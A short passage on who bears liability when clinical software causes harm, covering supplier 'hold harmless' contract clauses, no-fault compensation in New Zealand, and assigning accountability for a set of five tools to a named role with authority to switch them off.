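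Koppel and Kreda reported in *JAMA* in 2009 that suppliers of health record software used "hold harmless" clauses, which left hospitals and clinicians liable even for faults the supplier knew about. Such a clause decides whether the supplier or the hospital pays, but it generally doesn't bind the patient. Before signing, a hospital should check for one and ask the supplier to agree instead to give notice of updates, provide access to logs and join any investigation.

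In many countries, the patient may receive no compensation if everyone took reasonable care and no product was defective. New Zealand avoids much of this problem by compensating people for treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. Elsewhere, the hospital can at least decide in advance who must act. Reid and colleagues recommend attaching accountability to named roles, such as the system's owner or the person who approved it, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake. For the five tools, that means making one person accountable for the combination and giving them the authority to switch off any tool.
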